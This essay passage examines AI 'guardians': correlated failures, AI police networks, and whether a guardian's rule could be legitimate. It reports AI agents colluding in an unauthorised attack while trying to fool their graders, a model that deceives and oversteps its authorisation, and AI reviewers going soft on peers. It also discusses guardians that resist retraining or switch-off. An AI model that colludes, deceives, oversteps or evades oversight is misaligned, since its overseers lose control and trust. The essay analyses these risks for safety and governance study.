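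Starting the AI researchers off with ideas from experienced humans didn't improve their results. This suggests repairs could be done faster without human ideas, but it also gives developers a reason to leave humans out. An AI that repaired its successor without human involvement might pass on any blind spot the two shared.

Successors can also get worse by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to combine this persistence with staying within set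 limits. Mint also reports that in simulations the UK's AI Security Institute found the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks.

A guardian would face the same trade-off, with more at stake. One that gave up easily would let threats through, but one that never gave up might treat the limits on its authority as another obstacle. These are only a few models from one company, so they don't establish a trend. OpenAI also found the fault before release, when it could still keep the model off the market. People who relied on a guardian for their safety might find it much harder to refuse the next version, especially if the old one had started losing to its enemies.

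### Why five guardians can fail together

Several guardians could be safer than one because they might not all fail at once. If five guardians each fail 1 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion.

If a tenth of each guardian's failures came from a cause that affects all five, that cause would make them all fail together 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or one time in a thousand, which is ten million times as often as in the first calculation. Adding another 45 guardians would hardly help, because the same cause would disable all 50. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause would halve the danger.

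Copies of one AI share nearly all their causes of failure. They have the same weights, so any false belief or bad aim learned in training is present in every copy. One trick could also defeat a thousand copies of the best guardian, which is the same weakness that Banks's swarms have.

Models from different companies are better, but perhaps not by much. The companies may train them on similar text, hire researchers who learned the same methods, and use the same public tests. If a test fails to measure some kind of deception, every company that relies on it can miss it. The guardians might also run on the same chips and get their news from the same sources. In *Excession*, the stolen warships had separate Minds, but they all believed the same lying colleague.

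Real variety would probably mean different designs, training data, hardware and overseers. If one design is clearly the safest, variety also means building some guardians that are less safe. This may still be worthwhile, because a guardian that fails 3 per cent of the time for its own reasons can add more protection to a group than one that fails 1 per cent of the time for the same reason as the others.

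Extra guardians help only when the working ones can make up for the failure of another. They can do this fairly easily when one misses a threat, because any other guardian that notices it can warn the rest. It is harder when a guardian attacks, because the damage may be complete before the others react. If each of five guardians has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning bad, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. With 50 guardians it is about 39 per cent. If any guardian could kill everyone by itself, 50 would be much more dangerous than one.

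A voting rule could solve part of this problem. Suppose at least three of the five guardians must agree before any of them can use serious force. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong together is about one in 100,000. The rule also prevents two bad guardians from starting a war or blocking a necessary intervention. But it works only if something physically stops a guardian from acting alone, and errors with a shared cause would still defeat it about one time in a thousand.

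### AI police and defensive laboratories

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, argue that a full solution to AI safety has to cover every AI on Earth. One option they consider is a "net of AIs as AI police", in which AIs watch one another. Together the AIs would be far more intelligent than any single member, so they could stop one that tried to grow without limit. Turchin and colleagues compare this to the immune system stopping a cancerous cell.

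A single guardian such as Goertzel's AI Nanny could also do police work. But a net of AIs has members with different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals doesn't decide everyone's future. Turchin and colleagues admit that some members' goals might be bad for humans. They expect the net to hold together if its members benefit from cooperation and have a peaceful way to settle disputes. Space would help, because even very ambitious AIs could expand towards different stars without getting in one another's way.

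They suggest that a net could grow out of open research. If many teams share their ideas, data and results, no team gets far ahead, and one that suddenly stops sharing attracts attention. For example, German scientists stopped publishing about uranium in 1939, a sign that they might be working on a bomb. An AI that left the net to improve itself in secret would also start out weaker than the others combined, so they might have time to stop it.

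The net might have little time to respond. If its other members were together 16 times as capable as the rogue, and the rogue doubled its abilities every week while theirs stayed the same, the rogue would catch up in four weeks. The other members therefore have to notice the rogue quickly or keep improving too. They must also be able to defend people. Yudkowsky's old worry that attack may be much easier than defence at the limits of technology applies to a net as much as to a single guardian.

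In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023), a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, expects regulation to reduce the danger from rogue AIs but not eliminate it. As a "Plan B", he proposes that a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies build defensive AIs. The laboratories would be independent of governments, though governments would provide much of the money. Their only mission would be to defend humanity, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

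Bengio wants several laboratories mainly to avoid a single point of failure. If one produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several good ones at least as capable. If one country stopped being a democracy, the others would have comparable AIs to balance it. He also thinks a dictatorship would make worse decisions about AI. He compares it to a machine-learning system that considers only one interpretation of its data, whereas democratic decision-making weighs several. A group of guardians that really disagreed about ambiguous evidence would have the same advantage as a democracy, and might spare the vaccine laboratory.

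These proposals differ on openness. Turchin and colleagues see open research as a way to catch cheats, although they cite Bostrom's objection that it could speed up dangerous work. Bengio would have the laboratories share their progress with one another but keep much of it from everyone else, because a rogue AI with internet access could read about the defences and plan around them. He is probably right to keep the details of the defences secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work, and they often find mistakes that a small group of colleagues has missed.

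In both proposals, sharing keeps the guardians roughly equal in strength, which they need to restrain one another, but it also makes them more alike. If five laboratories adopt the same training method because it gives the best results, a hidden flaw in the method will affect all five guardians. Bengio wants the groups to pursue different approaches independently, which would help, but a laboratory that fell behind would be tempted to copy the leader. Its partners would want it to, since a weak guardian adds little protection.

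Bengio also concedes that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. Until somebody does, any laboratory in his network could produce the kind of rogue AI it was founded to fight. The network is better suited to containing a single rogue AI than to preventing one.

### Guardians that fight, and guardians that collude

Turchin and colleagues leave open whether a net of AIs would be stable. It might collapse into war, or one AI might defeat the rest and rule as a dictator. The researchers hope that enough mutual surveillance would stop a dangerous AI from quickly killing everybody with a huge bomb or an engineered virus.

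They also report that Bostrom and others found the risk is smaller when fewer teams compete to build advanced AI. More teams make it more likely that at least one takes very little care. This is a serious objection to creating many guardians in a hurry, but it applies less to a world that already has several well-made ones. A group of laboratories that agreed not to race, as Bengio proposes, would avoid some of the danger.

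Guardians might also cooperate with one another against the people they serve. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 settle the future of the world in a private bargain, and in *Excession*, a group of Minds arranges a war. Real AIs did something similar in July 2026, on a much smaller scale.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are AIs that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant them to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, and most of the attackers seem to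 have been looking for ways to fool the system they thought would mark their work.

Most of the other 500 agents had presumably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late for it, rather than refusing to take part. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. One agent decided to stay out because it recognised the activity as malicious. A few others limited what they did, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Agents considered alerting a human in three to six cases, but none did.

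This is the closest thing to real evidence about shared causes of failure. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model. Nearly all of them recognised the same opportunity and made the same bad decision. Their common training may explain this, but so may the impossible tasks or seeing other agents do the same. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Guardians need to communicate to coordinate, so bad reasoning could spread among them in the same way even if they started out quite different.

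These agents mostly didn't betray one another for individual gain, although people sometimes hope that AIs in a conspiracy would. Some gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group, and the investigators noticed no free-riding on the others' work. Such loyalty would be valuable among good guardians but very dangerous if their network went wrong.

The 90 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often guardians would collude, because nobody had told these agents to police one another, the test itself invited them to hack, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. OpenAI also never intended to release the main model. An AI trained specifically to report misconduct might do much better. But the incident is evidence against the idea that AIs will keep one another honest simply because there are many of them.

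Other evidence supports this. A study summarised on Anthropic's blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't band together and escape from tests, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

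The investigation of the attack was also a small test of how well AI can police other AI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, most far too long for people to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI analysts. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

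So a second check by a similar AI made the result worse. The investigators didn't catch any analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes.

The investigation also used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, or roughly $300 per record. Checking a billion projects a year at that price would cost about $300 billion, but computing will probably get cheaper, and most projects would need only a quick look. People could then spend their limited time on the cases where a mistake would be hardest to undo, and on a random sample of the rest to get some idea of what the AIs were missing.

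## What would make a guardian's rule legitimate?

A guardian could pass every test of reliability and still have no right to rule. Political philosophers distinguish the power to make people obey from the right to their obedience, and a conqueror may have only the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes three things people can mean when they say a government has authority. The weakest is that the government is justified in giving and enforcing orders. A stronger claim is that people have a duty to follow its orders because the government gave them. The strongest adds a right to rule that others must respect.

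A guardian needs only the weakest of these arguments to justify stopping a murderer. A passer-by who wrestles a knife from an attacker is justified in using force, and doesn't become anyone's ruler by doing so. But to prevent an engineered plague, a guardian has to act before the attack begins. It needs a stronger argument to justify watching people who have done nothing wrong and telling honest laboratories what they may not study.

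### Raz's case for obeying a competent guardian

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz supplies the most promising one. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He calls his answer the service conception, because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains its two main conditions:

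- People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority's orders than if they try to follow those reasons directly. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. This is the independence condition.

Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what this requires. Once the board has weighed the arguments, its rule replaces them, so a member who wants to bring an inflatable slide doesn't reconsider the question each time.

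A competent guardian does well on the first condition. Suppose a geneticist wants to publish her work on viruses. She already has an overwhelming reason not to help anyone start a pandemic, but she can't always tell which results are dangerous. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, she makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, while a guardian that is right 99.9 per cent of the time makes one. Obeying the guardian helps her do better at what she already wanted to do. The guardian can also help laboratories that would all like to slow down but don't dare do it alone.

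Raz's account also limits the guardian's authority. Being entitled to control the geneticist's viruses doesn't entitle it to choose her husband, even if it could choose a better one, because people have good reason to make that choice themselves. Tegmark's gatekeeper, which forbids only one thing, therefore looks much better than his benevolent dictator. But the gatekeeper also decides permanently whether humanity will build a superintelligence, and perhaps people should make that decision themselves, even if they make it badly. Placani thinks such cases are a problem for Raz, because people may have no common scale for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of making their own.

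Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise they obey the right authority only by luck. This requirement is hard to meet when the authority is a superintelligence. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 delivers peace and cures before it kills everyone, so its subjects would have had plenty of evidence that obeying it worked. Placani argues that false beliefs of this kind can explain people's obedience but can't justify it. She also cites a case in which someone believes a tall ladder is stable but won't climb it before checking, because so much depends on being right. Even more depends on being right about a guardian that would rule the world, and nobody yet knows how to check whether one can be trusted.

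### "What makes you boss?"

Even a guardian that people could check might lack the right to give orders. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, by the philosopher David Estlund, argues that authority doesn't follow from expertise, and calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. An expert may be correct, but Estlund asks, "what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that her neighbour should stop smoking has no right to break into his house and take his cigarettes.

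In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers giving more political power to economists or college graduates. He argues that because some reasonable citizens could distrust these groups, we can't justifiably expect everyone to accept their decisions as legitimate. He doesn't claim that anyone has strong reason to distrust them. Reasonable people could have far more doubts about a superintelligence. They might suspect that it had learned the wrong goals or that its makers had given it secret instructions, and they could be reasonable even if both suspicions were false.

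In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says there is sometimes a satisfactory answer to why someone should be the boss, but "because I know best" isn't one. He thinks expertise can justify political authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though not necessarily to every crazy person.

Caplan has two good replies. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he points out that majorities boss people around too. A panel of economists that blocks a majority's tariff is mostly stopping the majority from bossing consumers. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that "because I know best", when true, seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's standard comes close to assuming that democracy is right in order to prove it.

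The first reply suits a guardian well. A company that builds a dangerous AI imposes a risk of death on eight billion people without asking them, so a gatekeeper that stops it protects everyone else from a boss. A world with no guardian also needs justifying, since the people in it didn't agree to its risks either. But this argument works only for clear cases. In other cases, somebody has to decide whether the company's AI is dangerous or whether the virus is for a vaccine, and if the guardian decides because it knows best, Estlund's objection applies again.

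Expertise also doesn't determine which people a guardian may govern. If Norway's tax office were much better run than Sweden's, Swedes would still have no duty to send it their taxes. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. The Minnesota Law Review's summary of Raz's article describes a related criticism, that a government needs a special bond with the people it governs. Raz considers whether their consent or their membership of a community might create that bond. A guardian that one country built for the whole world would have neither the consent of the people it governed nor a shared community with them.

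### The kindly master

Even if people did consent and the guardian was always kind, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. The republican tradition in political philosophy, to which he belongs, defines freedom as the absence of a master. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes all his life still isn't free, because he acts only with the master's permission. In Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects.

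Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might keep humans as pets if humans are lucky, and argues that even the pets of kind owners are unfree. Democratic governments also interfere in people's lives, but citizens can argue with them, and a government that fails to convince its citizens loses power. As a last resort, citizens could overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, so even a friendly superintelligence would lack this check.

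Sparrow argues that even a well-designed guardian that never wanted to harm anyone could dominate people, because domination depends on what the guardian could do if it wanted to. Only a guardian that *could not* act against people's interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and points out that fixing its desires forever would be dangerous if its idea of human interests was slightly wrong.

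This loss of freedom would probably affect daily life. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail it with a superintelligence, however friendly. Like employees with moody bosses, they would try to please it in case it changed its mind, and would find it harder to plan while worrying about how it would react.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument also applies to God. God, as many philosophers imagine him, is wiser and stronger than any AI, and nobody could remove him from power. If domination is bad enough that people shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist, they shouldn't want God to exist either. Anyone who hopes there is a God must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

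Luck would reject the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines humanity growing decadent and fearful, and deciding to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A friendly AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can stops it. The second AI dominates humanity but brings about a clearly better future. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because without it the children would lose adequate care and intimacy. He concludes that people should want the best amount of freedom, which allows for a ruler who interferes only when it is right to.

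The example shows that freedom isn't all that matters, and Sparrow partly agrees, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But Luck's argument depends on having the right ruler, and he isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. Readers know that his imaginary AI has good motives because he tells them, but the people living under it would see only a machine that had overruled them. People also can't choose whether God exists, but they can choose whether to build a guardian.

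Another objection is that republicans ask for a kind of freedom nobody has. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that a large enough group of ordinary people could overpower any individual if they acted together, so on Pettit's definition everyone is always dominated. The best answer is probably that domination comes in degrees, as Pettit accepts. Millions of neighbours would have to agree on a plan before they could enslave someone, and most would refuse or fail to take part, whereas a single guardian would only have to change its mind.

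### Appeals, exits and off switches

Pettit thinks interference stops being arbitrary if people can effectively contest it. A guardian could therefore publish its reasons, hold hearings and let juries overrule it. These checks would be worth having even if the guardian could ignore them, because an honest guardian would learn about its mistakes. But they wouldn't end domination in Pettit's sense, because the guardian would obey a jury only as long as it chose to. If there were several guardians with different overseers, and each could stop the others from defying a court, people would at least not depend on the goodwill of one machine, though the guardians could still agree to defy the courts together.

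The right to leave seems like a simpler protection. Some philosophers argue that people who stay in a country and enjoy its benefits have tacitly agreed to its laws. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's orders because he doesn't jump into the sea. Many of the Culture's citizens do live on ships they can't control, but unlike Hume's passenger, they can leave fairly safely. The political philosopher A. John Simmons holds that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, dissent is easy, and the consequences of dissent aren't prohibitive. By his standard, a Culture citizen who stays has consented more clearly than most people on Earth have to their governments.

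A guardian against extinction can't give people much freedom to leave. If people could leave a gatekeeper's territory and build a superintelligence somewhere else, the gatekeeper would have failed. Contact follows dangerous emigrants, but a guardian that couldn't would have to keep everyone in. The narrower its job, the more it could still leave to the people who dislike it. It could exempt them from most of its rules, for example by letting a community refuse its medicine, advice and robots while accepting inspections for dangerous viruses.

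Giving people the power to remove the guardian would meet Sparrow's objection most directly. They could run it on chips that stop working each year unless seven of twelve keyholders in different countries renew them, so six refusals would end its rule. If a would-be tyrant had an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each keyholder, he would have about a one in 20,000 chance of controlling at least seven, enough to keep the guardian running against the wishes of the rest. He would have about a one in 1,800 chance of controlling at least six, enough to switch off everyone's protection.

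This might work for a guardian of limited intelligence, but a superintelligence could secretly make other chips or persuade the keyholders that switching it off would be a disaster. That might even be true, because people who had relied on a guardian for decades might have lost the ability to protect themselves. The off switch would be a poor check if the keyholders were afraid to use it.

People might do better to use their power early, while they can still resist a guardian. They could let a weak guardian do one job, see how it behaved, and vote before each increase in its power. When Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him. He was still his own master in an important sense, because he chose to be tied up and knew when he would be released.

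Later generations wouldn't have consented to the guardian's rule. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no law should bind people for longer. The AI Nanny's 200-year rule would last more than ten times as long. But if the Nanny abolished involuntary death early on, as part of its job, this objection might weaken, because many of the people who had voted for it would still be alive when its rule ended.

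None of these protections fully works against a guardian that nobody can resist. Hearings depend on its cooperation, letting people leave its rule would defeat its purpose, and an off switch works only if the guardian lets people use it. The protections are more effective while the guardian is still weak, which is a reason to settle the terms of its rule before it becomes strong and to give it no more power than the job needs.

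### Guardians that hide

Nobody can consent to a hidden protector god, appeal against its decisions or vote it out, because nobody is sure that it exists. Raz's defence of authority doesn't make it legitimate either, because he requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, and a protector god changes what happens to people without giving them any orders to obey.

The philosopher Bernard Williams criticised a human version of this arrangement. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought the right act was the one that produced the most happiness, had argued that some acts might be right only if nobody heard about them, and that this doctrine should be kept fairly quiet too. An enlightened few would then act on the true theory while everyone else followed simpler rules. Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial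 governors. As the name suggests, the few treat everyone else as a population to manage, and never have to defend their principles to the people who live with the results.

Concealment also makes rulers' mistakes harder to correct. If a protector god decided that a little more suffering would be good for people's characters, no doctor or grieving parent could tell it that it was wrong, so only the god itself could check its reasoning.

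Tegmark's protector god hides because open rescues would spoil people's feeling of control, and that feeling does matter. A child learning to ride a bicycle gets more from a ride she thinks she is making alone, even if her father is still holding the saddle.

But her father lets go in the end, and she would probably forgive him if she found out. The protector god never plans to let go or to tell anyone. There are more honest ways to get the benefit. In many drug trials, patients agree not to know until afterwards whether they are receiving the drug or a placebo. People could similarly vote for a guardian that hid its individual rescues, as long as they knew that it existed and what rules it followed. Judges could see its records, and everyone else could see them after 50 years. Some of the benefit would be lost, and some people would always wonder whether they had earned their luck. That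 seems a smaller loss than being ruled in secret, although people who grew up believing they were on their own might disagree.

Secrecy about methods is easier to defend. If a guardian published the exact pattern it looked for in DNA orders, criminals would learn how to avoid it. Voters can approve that kind of secret in advance without knowing the details, as they do with police informers. They can't approve the decoy treaty in *AI 2027*, because it is meant to make them believe they have agreed to something else.

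### The people nobody asked

Guardians also affect people outside the society they answer to. The Culture's own rule is that people affected by a local vote may take part in it. Under that rule, the people of Azad should have had a vote on whether to bring down their empire, and the Chelgrians on whether to have a revolution, but the Culture asked neither.

The international relations scholar Chris Brown discussed the Culture's interference as a case of liberal intervention in a 2001 article, "'Special Circumstances': Intervention by a Liberal Utopia". Liberals must either abandon the people a cruel empire tortures or overthrow it and impose a government its people never chose. John Stuart Mill accepted the second course in *On Liberty* (1859), where he called despotism legitimate for "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Banks's statistical defence of the Culture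 is uncomfortably similar, although the Minds have much better records to support it than the British Empire had.

Banks seems to have felt some of this discomfort. He told Roberts that at its worst the Culture resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers. He thought this was better than nothing, and pointed out that the lady's family may have helped to make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture didn't cause the misery it tries to relieve. This is a fair defence of giving aid, but it doesn't justify choosing another society's government. The New Atlantis notes that at the end of *Matter* the Culture installs a servant named Holse as a local political leader, although nobody claims that he is especially clever or public-spirited.

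Humans are the outsiders in Banks's story "The State of the Art", in which a Contact ship secretly visits Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma wants the Culture to intervene and fix Earth's problems, while one of her colleagues recommends destroying the planet. The Culture decides to leave Earth alone as a control, to compare it with worlds where it interferes. Using a control is good statistical practice, but it is ethically objectionable here because several billion people are in the experiment without their knowledge. If a guardian could easily help people, it may need their consent even to leave them alone.

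Some readers doubt that even the Culture's own citizens have much say. The New Atlantis essay holds that all power stays with the Minds, which oversee the citizens' language, entertainment and hormones. If that is right, the Minds learn little from the votes except how well their methods are working, because a ruler that shapes what people want can expect their approval. Banks's own essay partly supports these readers. He writes that the planned economies of the twentieth century lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in setting their goals. Yet he also says the levers of political power in the Culture are very short, and it is hard to see how participation could be decisive if the machines could ignore it.

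The doubters may overstate their case. The Culture's citizens disagree about important things, and the minority that voted against the Idiran War stayed out of it. A wholly manipulated population would presumably have voted unanimously. But that minority included ships with Minds of their own, so the episode is better evidence that Minds can refuse other Minds than that humans can refuse them.

### Who writes the mandate?

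So far the guardian has been the ruler, but it could also faithfully serve a few bad people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a country. Past coups needed soldiers to fire and officials to sign papers, and many failed because enough of those people refused. AIs that could do the same work would remove this obstacle.

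They describe three main dangers. Leaders could replace people with AIs that are openly loyal to them. Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the AIs it helps build. A small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons. Their remedies include rules against using AI for coups, inspections for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions that can check one another.

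A guardian would be an ideal tool for such a coup because it already watches everybody and can defeat every army. Its owners wouldn't have to change its stated purpose, because they could describe their opponents as catastrophic threats. A guardian that perfectly obeys its authorised overseers is therefore safe only if they are. One that refuses bad orders gives more protection against bad overseers but is harder to correct. Authorisation may also mean little when the people who hold the power decide who is authorised, as with the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

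Sparrow suspects that money has kept people from noticing this. He observes that technology billionaires, including Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, have supported much of the research on friendly AI. He suggests that people who depend on such donors may prefer to ask whether a powerful machine is kind than whether anyone should have so much power. A donor's motives can't show that the research is wrong, and some of the same researchers worry about concentrated power. But the suspicion is a good reason to let people without a financial interest write the mandate.

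AI developers have begun to write rules about power for their own systems. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026, proposes three main questions for judging whether someone is gaining or using power legitimately:

- **Process.** Do they rely on methods that people widely recognise as fair, such as winning elections or building better products, or on fraud, coercion and getting round the law?
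- **Accountability.** Do courts, elections, a free press or other checks still apply to them?
- **Transparency.** Do they act openly, or do they depend on concealment?

The constitution compares Claude to one of the many hands that a seizure of power has always needed, and says Claude should refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. This addresses the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The three questions are also a sensible way to judge imagined guardians. A secret pivotal act by one company would fail all three, while a guardian that many governments debated in public and could later dismiss would pass.

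A company's statement of how its AI should behave isn't evidence that the AI will behave that way under pressure. Anthropic wrote these rules and also trains the models that are supposed to follow them. The constitution also gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, which sensibly guards against an AI with bad judgement but makes much depend on the people who oversee it. It was written for an AI that works for people in a world with functioning courts and elections, whereas a guardian might have to decide whether the only institutions able to judge it are legitimate.

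### Five tests

The arguments above suggest five tests. People should know that the guardian exists and what it does, consent to its rule, and be able to contest its decisions, escape it, and remove it. A guardian can pass a test partly, and some tests matter more than others. People need to trust a guardian less on the other points if they can remove it, and a guardian that nobody knows about fails the other tests almost automatically.

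None of the five guardians in the table clearly passes the test of removal. The Culture does best overall, largely because it is rich and safe enough to let people leave. The AI Nanny has the best chance of real consent, because Goertzel wants an open and democratic project to build it. The version of Consensus-1 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does worse than its popularity suggests, because most people who welcome it have been told about a different treaty.

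| Guardian | Known? | Consented to? | Contestable? | Escapable? | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture's Minds | Mostly: citizens know who runs things, but Special Circumstances works in secret | Partly: citizens vote and choose to stay, but nobody asks outsiders | Partly: anyone can propose a ballot, but machines carry out the result | Mostly: citizens can leave if they give up its technology, but its targets can't | No: only other Minds could overthrow a Mind |
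| Gatekeeper | Unclear: Tegmark's scenario doesn't depend on it | Unclear: its builders might ask people first, but later generations get no choice | No: an appeal can't change its one goal | No: the ban fails if anyone can leave it | No: that would probably take the second superintelligence it exists to prevent |
| Protector god | No: it hides, and many doubt it exists | No: people can't agree to a rule they don't know about | No: nobody can tell which events were its decisions | No: nobody knows where its power ends | No: nobody knows there is anything to remove |
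| AI Nanny | Yes: it rules openly | Possibly: a democratic project could ask people before the launch | Partly: it must listen to thoughtful critics, but it decides whether they are right | No: it watches the whole world | Not by people: it hands over to another AI within 200 years |
| Consensus-1 | Partly: the public knows about it but sees only the decoy treaty | No: China's government agrees on false terms, and neither people knows the real ones | No: its first duty outranks any later order | No: it runs on the chips that replace all others in both countries | No: its designers made it resist retraining |
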